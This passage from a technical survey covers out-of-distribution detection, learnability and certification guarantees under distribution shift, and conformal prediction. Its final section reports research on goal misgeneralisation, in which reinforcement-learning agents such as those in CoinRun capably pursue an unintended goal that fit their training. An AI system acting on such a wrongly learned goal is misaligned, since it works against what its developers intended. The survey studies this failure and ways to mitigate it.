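Missing features account for only part of the misses. To measure that part, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled features of both familiar and new images. A real detector has no labelled examples of the new images it will meet, so the oracle gives a rough upper limit on what a detector could achieve with the same features. For four networks trained on ImageNet, even the oracle could not fully separate familiar images from those in ImageNet-OOD, which come from classes outside the 1,000 the networks were trained on. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

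The oracle still did clearly better than the ordinary detectors, which means that the features held information the detectors didn't use. Mahalanobis distance uses every direction of the feature space, including many unrelated to the difference between the familiar images and the new ones. Li and colleagues therefore kept only the directions in which the combined familiar and new features vary most, choosing the number that gave the best AUROC. This added over 10 points on average. But the choice requires having the new images already, and it doesn't transfer. In one network, the 32 directions that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and the nature photographs of iNaturalist.

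In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested 19 settings, including documents and newsgroup posts. A linear classifier with access to the labels could identify the new class with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. The worst case was a newsgroup about Mac hardware, where the classifier reached 0.88 and the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

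Balachandran also gives a reason to be suspicious of very bad results. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on office memos, far worse than guessing. The memos were supposed to be new, but the network had trained on them and they were among the detector's examples of familiar documents, so the detector had correctly scored them as familiar. With memos removed from the training data, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

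### Doubt about the label is not doubt about the source

Output scores have the same problems, because a network computes its outputs from its features. They also fail to distinguish uncertainty about which label applies from uncertainty caused by a new kind of input. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network can reasonably be uncertain which one the label refers to. When Li and colleagues tested how well output scores separated these familiar photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

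Detectors also often mistake new images for familiar ones. Networks were as confident about pictures of striped patterns, which are not an ImageNet class, as they were about familiar images, so the output scores did no better than chance at telling the two apart. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Across 14 larger networks and three collections of new images, the softmax score detected an average of 34% of the new images at a 5% false alarm rate, and the other output scores detected less than 40%.

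Li and colleagues report even lower figures for language. They gave sentence pairs drawn from image captions to BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Detection based on its output scores caught 4% to 5% of these pairs, about what flagging 5% of all cases at random would achieve. This is less alarming than it looks because the caption pairs pose the same task with the same three possible answers, so the model may well be right about most of them.

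### Why the usual remedies fall short

One remedy is to combine the two kinds of score. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis and softmax scores, which helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Combining the scores doesn't help when a new input, such as a dog, has the features of a known class, such as cats, because both scores are then wrong.

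Ensembles detect new inputs by the disagreement between their models. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though an unfamiliar input remains just as unfamiliar. They trained a linear classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks on top of a fixed network and tracked the range of weights that fitted the data. As the data grew, the range narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of a single model. The argument is most convincing for simple models like this one. Large networks that fit the same data can still give different outputs on other inputs, so unless they make the same errors, they may go on disagreeing about new inputs however much familiar data they are trained on.

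Outlier exposure, which trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on sample outliers, improved detection for most collections of new classes when Li and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10. It didn't help with handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs they used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes in corrupted images or photographs from other sources. Training a network to have low confidence on a wide range of unusual images can make it worse at labelling unusual images that it would otherwise get right.

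A more direct approach is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues consider an extra class the most natural solution in principle, but only if its examples represent what the system will meet. They note that the surprises a self-driving car meets are different each time.

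### Why density models prefer simple images

Density models can also miss plainly new cases, even though they learn from the inputs themselves and no labelling task limits what they represent. Besides the model that rated house numbers as more probable than familiar photographs, Nalisnick and colleagues trained one on pictures of clothing, and it rated handwritten digits as more probable than unseen clothing. It needed only 1.83 bits per pixel for the digits but 2.96 for the clothing, and fewer bits mean higher probability. With the house numbers, the problem was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it.

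Detectors that rely on a density model can miss new data partly because those data vary less than the training data. Suppose the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model has learned this curve exactly. New data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.3 cluster around the peak of the curve, so the model gives them an average log density of −0.96, compared with −1.42 for the training data. It therefore rates the new data as more probable. A model trained on the narrow data would instead give most of the wide data a low density. This fits the finding that a model trained on images of house numbers rates CIFAR-10 photographs as less probable.

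With images, the narrow data are roughly the simple pictures, which have smooth backgrounds and little detail. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) finds that many kinds of network give such pictures higher density, even after training on a single sample. The failure may occur mainly with images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that it is rare in tabular data.

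Li and colleagues make a more basic objection. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input x is new depends on the ratio

p(x | new) / p(x | familiar),

and a density model supplies only the bottom half. In their example, familiar cases follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new cases one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model centred correctly on 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A wildly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives 0.92, the best that any score can do here. It treats larger values as more novel, and the ratio also rises with x. If the new cases had been centred on −2 instead, the same wrong model would have had an AUROC of 0.08. Which density model detects best therefore depends on what the new cases are, and accuracy on the familiar ones doesn't settle it.

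*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several of the many repairs researchers have tried, including likelihood ratios, corrections for an image's complexity and tests of typicality. A typicality test flags inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) report that it succeeded in several of the cases where plain density had failed. Li and colleagues reply that typicality depends on which property one measures. For example, the exact centre of a 1,000-dimensional bell curve is very unusual in its distance from the centre but typical in the average of its coordinates.

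Likelihood ratios use a second model, such as a model of images in general, to supply the missing numerator. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that this method is principled rather than a patch, and Li and colleagues' own use of Bayes' rule supports them. But the second model amounts to an assumption about what the new cases will be like, and the method can only be as good as that assumption. The same problem affects Li and colleagues' closing recommendation to develop methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

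*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* describes a recent fix that compares each input with stored familiar examples and distorts it more strongly the less it resembles them. The distortion lowers the density of new inputs. The method still works when the density model receives only meaningless noise in place of the image, which suggests that it detects new inputs mainly through the comparison with stored examples, not through the density model.

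### Catching errors instead of novelty

A score can help detect new cases without measuring novelty itself, much as a thermometer helps diagnose infections although it measures only temperature. The feature scores in the previous section caught around 80% of images that were very different from ImageNet. Li and colleagues don't deny such results, but their experiments undermine the assumption that if a detector works on one kind of new case, it will also work on others.

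Other critics think novelty is the wrong thing to detect. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2022) objects that researchers justify detectors by the need to catch a classifier's failures, but test them on whether they can spot images from an outside dataset. The paper recommends testing them on the classifier's actual mistakes. Guérin and colleagues agree, and add that it is counterproductive to expect a detector to accept a training image that the network misclassifies.

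The best score depends on the choice of target. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently on ImageNet. The table gives average AUROCs for three of the detectors. GRAM uses activity statistics from many layers of the network.

| Score | Familiar errors against correct answers | New images against correct answers | New images against familiar errors |
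|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM detects new images well but is useless for finding mistakes on familiar ones. The softmax score finds those mistakes well but often confuses them with new images. This confusion is harmless if the user wants to reject both, but it matters if mistakes and new images need different responses, such as asking a second doctor about a hard case but ordering new training data for an unknown disease.

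Designing detectors to catch errors rather than novelty also fits Li and colleagues' advice that under mild covariate shift, such as scans from another hospital, developers should usually want the model to work on the new data, not just flag it. But an error detector can't recover information missing from the features it uses. The network that mistakes dogs for cats is wrong about every dog, and an error detector using the same features has no more information than a novelty detector.

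### Broader training and lists of likely surprises

If the features are missing because the task was narrow, training on more varied data should help, and Li and colleagues agree that it does. At a 5% false alarm rate, the softmax score detected 17% of ImageNet-OOD with a small network trained only on ImageNet, and 44% with the largest version of DINOv2, which was pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. Even then, the oracle's shortfall was over 5 points, and the best practical detector did worse than the oracle. As with SSB-hard, some of the strongest results came from networks that had already trained on ImageNet-21k, the source of the "new" images. Those results are a poor test of novelty detection, but such pretraining does help a user when the pretraining data covers the unexpected images they encounter.

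Broad training helps less when the new case differs only in a detail that matters to a narrow task. Yang and colleagues used a version of DINOv2 without adapting it to their eight specialised collections. When set to catch 95% of images from other domains, it wrongly flagged only 1% of familiar images, but this rose to 81% when it had to catch 95% of images from unseen classes within the same domain. The network trained on the narrow task wrongly flagged fewer. Adapting the model isn't a simple solution, because further training on a single domain can make it lose the broad features it started with, as *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) points out.

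Yang and colleagues tried to get both benefits by training a network to classify its training images and also to predict the parts of DINOv2's features that don't distinguish the classes. False alarms at 95% recall fell from 26% to 14% for images from other domains and from 70% to 59% for unseen classes in the same domain. They describe the same-domain problem as "largely unsolved".

With an image-and-text model, developers can also supply a list of other names in advance and flag any picture that fits one of them better than the names of the familiar classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested this on 655 photographs that ImageNet had mislabelled and that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One, labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. These cases are unusually hard because people had already checked each one and accepted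 the wrong label. The best of eight conventional classifiers, with the best of 21 scores, caught 36% of them at a 5% false alarm rate.

The table shows the average for eight image-and-text models with different lists of names.

| Names of unfamiliar things | Share of new images caught |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 5,000 words from a general dictionary database, chosen to be unlike the familiar classes | 25% |
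| About 19,600 close relatives of the familiar classes, suggested by a language model | 41% |
| The correct names of the new images | 86% |

The last row is an oracle, since nobody would have those names beforehand. It shows that these models represent most of what sets the new images apart, and that the detector mainly lacks information about what to look for. Li and colleagues found the same when they used the new images to choose the best feature directions. A list of close relatives supplies some of that information, and is useful when the possibilities are reasonably well known, as with a catalogue of diseases that a diagnostic system was not trained to recognise. But even the best of the eight models missed about half of the new images when given the suggested names.

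## What can be proved about when a generalisation can be trusted?

Any detector that accepts some inputs can fail completely, because all the new cases might be among them. *GradPCA* (2025) includes a "no free lunch" theorem that for every detector and training distribution, there is some distribution of new cases on which the detector does no better than guessing. A useful guarantee therefore has to rule out some distributions of new cases or allow the system to decline some cases. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for agents.

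### When new cases are detectable

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask which situations must be ruled out for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to be learnable. They start from a list of possible situations, each with one distribution of familiar cases and one of new cases. An algorithm trains only on familiar cases. OOD detection is learnable for that list if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the performance of the best detector available to it as its training set grows, whichever situation it faces and however common new cases are.

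When familiar and new cases overlap, an algorithm that has seen only familiar cases generally can't learn the best detector. Suppose one kind of blurred scan accounts for 30% of familiar cases and 60% of new ones. If 1% of all cases are new, nearly all the blurred scans are familiar, and the best detector accepts them. If half of all cases are new, two thirds of the blurred scans are new, and the best detector flags them. The algorithm has no evidence about how common new cases will be, so it has to guess, as Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) explain in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*.

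Fang and colleagues prove that even when familiar and new data don't overlap, detection can remain unlearnable if the detector's rules have a finite VC dimension, which is enough for ordinary learning. Detection becomes learnable if there are only finitely many possible inputs and the algorithm can choose from almost every conceivable detector. Digital images meet the condition on inputs in principle, but there are about 10^7,400 possible colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, so the result is of little practical use. A more realistic restriction is that the familiar data come from one of finitely many distributions. Learning then requires that, for each of these distributions, a single detector is close to the best possible against every kind of new data under consideration. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be learned when the data's density stays within fixed limits and some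 available detector makes no mistakes, and when new cases are at least a minimum distance from familiar ones. They leave open when a system can learn to detect new cases that closely resemble familiar ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri define uniform learnability as requiring a single rate of improvement for all situations on the list, so that developers could calculate in advance how many examples they need. They also define a weaker, non-uniform version, in which the algorithm must eventually stop with a good detector but may need far more examples in some situations than in others.

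Even the weaker version can fail when new and familiar cases don't overlap. Suppose all the new cases lie at a single point between 0 and 1, and familiar cases can lie anywhere else in that range. The new cases could be at any point the algorithm hasn't seen. To be sure of catching them, it would have to flag everything except exact repeats of its training cases, so it would also flag many familiar cases. If a share α of cases are new, Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every such situation. With one new case in a hundred, that bound is 0.99%, while a detector that accepts everything has an error of 1%.

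The table gives their results under stronger assumptions. A "no" means that no algorithm succeeds in every situation that fits the description.

| What the algorithm can assume | Good detector eventually | Number of examples known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and new cases don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
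| No overlap, and the density of one of them has a known smoothness | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| The same, and familiar cases have a density, so they can't pile up on the region's edge | Yes | No |

If there is a gap of known size, the algorithm can accept everything within that distance of a training case. Fang and colleagues note that the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues is also reliable in the long run under similar conditions. This fits the benchmark results, where nearest neighbours did much better on far cases than on near ones. But the gap has to exist in the representation the detector uses, and the network that gave dogs the features of cats left no gap there. The impossibility results also concern the worst of a set of possible situations, and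 Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do better in practice because nobody chooses the data to defeat them.

Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, relate OOD detection to learning from positive examples alone, with "familiar" as the positive class. Suppose the familiar region has one of a known set of shapes. The closure of the training cases is the set of points that belong to every shape containing all of those cases. If the shapes are intervals and the training cases run from 0 to 1, for example, the closure is the interval from 0 to 1. As long as the assumption about shapes holds, a detector that accepts only the closure never accepts an unfamiliar case. Whether it accepts enough familiar cases depends on how complex the shapes are. The conditions are stricter if the detector's own region must also be one of the shapes. Ben-David,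 Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, prove that one version of this stricter question can't be answered from the standard axioms of mathematics.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole context

A detector that flagged every new case would also flag many that the system gets right. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, therefore aim for a guarantee about errors. Their algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the new context. It then either rejects the new context or accepts it and returns a classifier. Apart from a small chance of failure, δ, it must meet two conditions:

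- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error rate in the new context is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs in the two contexts have the same distribution, it accepts.

Without completeness, an algorithm could meet the definition by rejecting everything. A rejection means only that the algorithm could not certify the classifier, which might still do well.

A rule with a single cut-off shows how this differs from detecting novelty. Suppose the right answer is "no" below some cut-off and "yes" above it. The training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and they are labelled "no" up to 0.40 and "yes" from 0.42. The true cut-off could be anywhere between these two values, and the learner chooses 0.41.

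In one new context, all inputs lie between 5 and 6. A good novelty detector would flag them all, even though the learner is right each time, because every cut-off that fits the training data gives the answer "yes" there. In another context, all inputs lie between 0.40 and 0.42. A detector would probably accept each one because it is well inside the training range, but the cut-offs that fit the training data give different answers for it. If the true cut-off is 0.40, the learner is wrong about every input between 0.40 and 0.41.

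Klivans and colleagues define the disagreement region as the set of inputs on which the plausible rules differ. An algorithm could accept a new context if, say, less than 5% of its inputs fall in this region, since the learner can't be wrong anywhere else. If nothing has changed, about 2% of inputs will fall there, and the algorithm will accept, as completeness requires.

The far context is safe only if the true rule is a cut-off. Many drugs do nothing below one dose and cause harm above another. A rule that gives "yes" from 0.41 to 3 and "no" above 3 fits the training data just as well. If that is the true rule, the learner is wrong about every input between 5 and 6, and it could not detect this from the training data or the new inputs.

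### When no available rule is perfect

Klivans and colleagues also cover cases where no rule in the learner's set is right about everything. The limit on the error then includes λ, the total error of the best joint rule, as in the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of this order. For example, if "cat" and "dog" swap meanings overnight, the algorithm must accept because the inputs haven't changed, and its classifier is then wrong every time. The guarantee still holds, but only because λ is 1, which allows for a classifier that is always wrong.

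Allowing for imperfect rules also changes which contexts the algorithm can accept. If the drug-like rule is true, a cut-off above 6 is right about every new input between 5 and 6 but wrong about 59% of the training inputs. No other cut-off has a smaller total error, so λ is 0.59. If the true rule is a simple cut-off, λ is 0. The algorithm gets the same data in both cases, so it can't tell which rule is true. To keep its error near 0 under the simple cut-off, it must answer "yes" to the new inputs, but under the drug-like rule that answer is always wrong, giving an error of 1 when λ is only 0.59. An algorithm with a guaranteed error close to λ must therefore reject the far context, even though it could accept that context if the true rule were assumed to be a perfect cut-off.

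### How long the computation takes

The disagreement region is easy to find on a line but can be hard to find when each input has many features. Klivans and colleagues also use moment matching, which compares the averages of the features, and of products of up to k features, between the two contexts. If any average differs too much, the algorithm rejects.

Moment matching works for rules that always lie between two polynomials with only a small gap on the training distribution. This gap depends on averages of products of features. If these averages match in the new context, the gap is small there too, so a polynomial that predicts well in training still predicts well in the new context.

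The table shows some of the running times, where d is the number of features and ε is the permitted error (beyond any error due to λ). A halfspace is a cut-off applied to a weighted sum of features. "Noisy" means that every available rule may make some errors.

| Rules | Training inputs | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave, such as a bell curve | Noisy | Polynomial in d/ε |
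| All halfspaces | Bell curve | Exact | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces | Bell curve or random bits | Noisy | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Random bits | Noisy | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

O omits constant factors, and Õ also omits slowly growing ones. If we ignore these factors, with 100 features and ε = 0.1, the second row gives about 40,000 steps and the third about 10^200. The results assume nothing about how inputs are distributed in the new context, but they assume that training inputs have a simple distribution, which photographs and text don't have. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to predicting numbers and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for certain neural networks with one hidden layer, whereas the image classifiers in the earlier sections have dozens of layers.

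Certifying a classifier can also be much harder than learning it. When the context stays the same, known algorithms learn convex regions in d dimensions in time that grows roughly as 2^√d. Klivans and colleagues prove that testable learning takes time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cd), for some constant c > 0.

### Testing the discrepancy directly

Discrepancy, the largest change between contexts in how often two rules disagree, is too strict in the cut-off example. If all cut-offs are considered, the discrepancy from the training context is 1 for the far context and 0.98 for the near one, so it hardly distinguishes them. The localised version from Chandrasekaran and colleagues compares the learned rule only with a restricted set of alternatives. If these are the cut-offs between 0.40 and 0.42, the localised discrepancy is 0 for the far context and 0.49 for the near one, assuming the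 near inputs are evenly spread.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues turn this into practical tests for several kinds of rule. For a region bounded by several halfspaces, the test only has to check whether the new context has unusually many inputs near the learned boundary. Some of their tests must accept any context from a wide class, even if it is far from the training distribution, so a benign shift needn't cause a rejection. Training and testing are also separate steps, so a developer with a large computer could train the classifier and a hospital could run the much faster test on its own unlabelled cases.

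### Rejecting single cases

Rejecting a whole context is wasteful if only some of its cases are doubtful. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee for a classifier that can decline individual cases, whatever distribution the new inputs come from. With high probability, the share of training-like cases it declines plus the share of new cases it accepts but gets wrong is at most ε. This holds for any set of rules with finite VC dimension, as long as the true rule belongs to the set and is the same in both contexts.

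The share of new cases the classifier declines is at most the share it declines on training-like cases plus the total variation distance between the contexts. For hospitals P and Q, which are 0.3 apart, a classifier that declines 1% of patients at P would decline at most 31% at Q. No fixed limit applies to every new context, because sometimes the classifier should decline all the cases.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier in the usual way. It then looks for another rule that agrees with the classifier on nearly all the training inputs but disagrees on many of the new ones, and rejects the new inputs on which they differ. It repeats this until it finds no more such rules. In the cut-off example, a cut-off at 0.40 agrees with the learned one on 99% of training inputs, so if many new inputs lie between 0.40 and 0.41, Rejectron rejects them. It accepts those between 5 and 6,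 because any cut-off that disagrees on them also disagrees on at least 59% of the training inputs. But if the possible rules include intervals, "yes from 0.41 to 3" fits the training data and disagrees with the classifier on all the inputs between 5 and 6. Rejectron then rejects them all, although the training data and the new inputs are the same as before.

The algorithm needs a batch of unlabelled new inputs because an adversary could otherwise find one ordinary-looking input that the classifier gets wrong and submit it thousands of times. Scoring each input separately would not reveal the repetition, which is obvious in a batch. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm on handwritten letters, using a classifier trained only on lower-case ones. It mostly rejected capitals and a simulated adversary's repeated errors, and was highly accurate on the rest. They warn that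 rejections can fall unfairly on people who are rare in the training data, and recommend collecting more varied data when this happens.

Protection against every possible shift takes more data than learning for a context that stays the same. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guaranteed error for n examples and a VC dimension of v is √(v/n) under arbitrary shifts and v/n without a shift. With v = 10 and 100,000 examples, these errors are 1% and 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower √(v/n) rate is unavoidable.

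In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show that declining single cases is computationally equivalent to rejecting a whole context if nothing is known about the training distribution, even though declining single cases seems harder. When an algorithm rejects a context, it has found some difference between the old and new inputs. The proof uses such differences repeatedly to divide the inputs into regions. In some regions the original algorithm accepts, in others nearly all the inputs are new, and in the rest nearly all are old. The combined system rejects single inputs only in the regions where nearly all are new. The equivalence also implies that testable learning of halfspaces is hard without assumptions about the training inputs, because an efficient algorithm for it would solve a long-standing open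 problem in learning theory. Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoid this obstacle by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the new context.

Efficient algorithms exist when the training distribution is simple. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that are lists of alternatives, each requiring several features to be present or absent. When the training inputs are random bits, its method reduces the running time for s alternatives and d features from d^Õ(√s) to d^O(log² s). The method also provides a whole-context test that must accept small shifts as well as identical distributions.

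### Ranges that contain the right answer

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, gives a range of answers instead of a single one. Suppose a model predicts a number, and 90% of its errors on 1,000 fresh labelled cases are at most 4 units. The prediction plus or minus 4 should then contain the right answer about 90% of the time. With a small correction for sample size, this is guaranteed for any model and any distribution, as long as the labelled cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

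A shift breaks this condition. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) restore the guarantee by importance-weighting the old errors. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for ranges that contain the right answer 90% of the time. Without a shift, the ordinary ranges did so 90.2% of the time on average. Under an artificial shift, this fell to 82.2%, and the correct weights raised it to 90.8%.

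The guarantee assumes that the chance of each answer given the input is unchanged, that the weights are known, and that the new context contains only inputs that could have occurred in the old one. In practice, users have to estimate the weights from unlabelled data, which makes the guarantee only approximate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) similarly handles label shift with weights from the ratio of the two distributions.

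Weighting also reduces the amount of useful data. A common formula for the effective number of cases is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where w is the weight of each case. With the weights for hospital Q from earlier, 1,000 patients from hospital P are worth about 613. If the old cases have an average weight of 1 and a new case has a weight above about 111, its range becomes infinite, which amounts to declining to answer.

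In the cut-off example, conformal prediction has the opposite strengths to testable learning. Fresh labelled cases from the training context will include some inputs between 0.40 and 0.42, so the guarantee applies there, although the prediction may have to include both "yes" and "no". The guarantee doesn't apply between 5 and 6, where there are no old cases to weight. Testable learning can certify answers there because it assumes that the rule has a particular form. Conformal prediction doesn't need that assumption, but it can't go beyond the range of the labelled data.

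### The link between the contexts

All the guarantees about errors assume some connection between the right answers in the two contexts. Goldwasser and colleagues' main result requires the same rule in both, and conformal prediction under covariate shift requires each answer to a given input to have the same probability in both. In testable learning with noisy labels, λ measures this connection. The theorems on OOD detection don't need such an assumption because they concern only whether an input is new.

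Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, improves the bound on error without removing λ. He replaces the training error and the discrepancy with one quantity that users can estimate from labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs. It is the largest value, over all rules f in the learner's set, of

(how often the classifier disagrees with f in the new context) − (f's error rate in training).

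The error in the new context is at most this quantity plus λ. In Mansour and colleagues' example of a single rule that is wrong 30% of the time, the quantity is −0.3 and λ is 0.6, so this bound also gives the correct 30%.

But estimating λ generally requires labels from the new context, and Stavropoulos points out that reweighting the training data to resemble the new inputs can make λ arbitrarily larger. A more flexible set of rules doesn't solve the problem. It is more likely to contain a rule that works in both contexts, but it also contains more rules that fit the training data and disagree elsewhere, so a sound test has to reject more inputs. Inputs between 5 and 6, for example, were safe with cut-offs but not with intervals. A large neural network can fit far more patterns than cut-offs or intervals can, so developers can certify its answers beyond the training data only if they know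 enough about the task to exclude most of those patterns or have some labels from the new context.

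## How can a system notice that its training fits more than one rule?

In the previous section, a cut-off and an interval both fitted the training data but gave opposite answers between 5 and 6. Systems that learn to act have the same problem. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward if it reaches a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to earn more reward, to train agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. On these levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

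Training data underdetermine a rule when several rules fit them equally well. Machine-learning researchers also call this underspecification. More data of the same kind doesn't help. The CoinRun agents trained on a great variety of program-generated layouts, but none separated the coin from the wall. In the test levels, the coins, walls and platforms are all familiar, and only the coin's position is new.

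### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one. This differs from an agent losing its ability to play and getting stuck on an unfamiliar level. They argue that goal misgeneralisation can be more dangerous, since a capable agent can bring about worse outcomes than an incompetent one. The failure is not caused by a badly chosen reward. The reward in CoinRun was correct, and an agent that runs past the coin scores badly on it.

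Nobody can observe a goal directly, so Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. Either it came from an agent with some goal R, or it came from a mechanical policy with no goal. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

p(τ | agent) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R),

where η(R) is how plausible each goal was beforehand. The probability under the second has the same form, with a sum over policies. If the reward is low and the first probability is higher, the behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation. On a small grid, a path to the place where the goal used to be was millions of times more probable under the goal-directed explanation. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the mechanical explanation was about 14 times more probable. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

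Sometimes the intended goal is unclear even to a person watching. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. That was a mistake if the developers wanted it to reach lines, but not if they wanted it to reach yellow things, and the training fits both goals.

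One system can contain two different wrong rules. The CoinRun agents had an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it in all 114 cases, past the position the critic rated highest, so someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

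### Which rule does training produce?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) points out that the concept of goal misgeneralization doesn't predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another that fits the training data. That depends on the learner's inductive biases, its tendencies to settle on some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Later work has found some regularities in these biases.

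Goal misgeneralisation depends partly on how often the training data separate the goals. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why smaller shares may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one training level in a hundred separates the goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that ends within 0.01 of the best possible score can produce that agent. In the paper's experiments with three maze games, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to separate the goals in two games, and 1% in the third, to avoid misgeneralisation.

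Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent against an adversary that looks for levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on that level. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret precisely on separating levels, where the wrong goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour, so the adversary supplies more of them. They prove that if this process gets within ε of its ideal solution, the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. The adversarial methods worked with 1% separating levels in a game where a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in a corner, and some worked with fewer. But in a game with keys and chests, the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible score from experience. The approach assumes that separating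 levels are available, or that the adversary can create them, and that the reward is correct on them.

An agent's earlier training matters too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, 96 of them on one object and then another. They then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs. The choices were consistent enough that, for about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Shape tended to matter more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem, so neither preference seems to be general. Features of the first goal also kept some of their value after training on the second.

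Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a weight and adding up the weights of an object's features to get its value. If all features are equally easy to learn, training on a goal changes the weights w as follows:

w ← w + φ (c − φ·w) / |φ|²,

where φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature, and c is the value at which learning stops. Let c be 1 and start with weights of zero. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" 0.5 each. A black cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 to "black" and 0.25 to "cross". The final weights are 0.75 for "cross", 0.5 for "red" and 0.25 for "black". The agent should therefore prefer a red ring to a black one, even though its latest goal was black.

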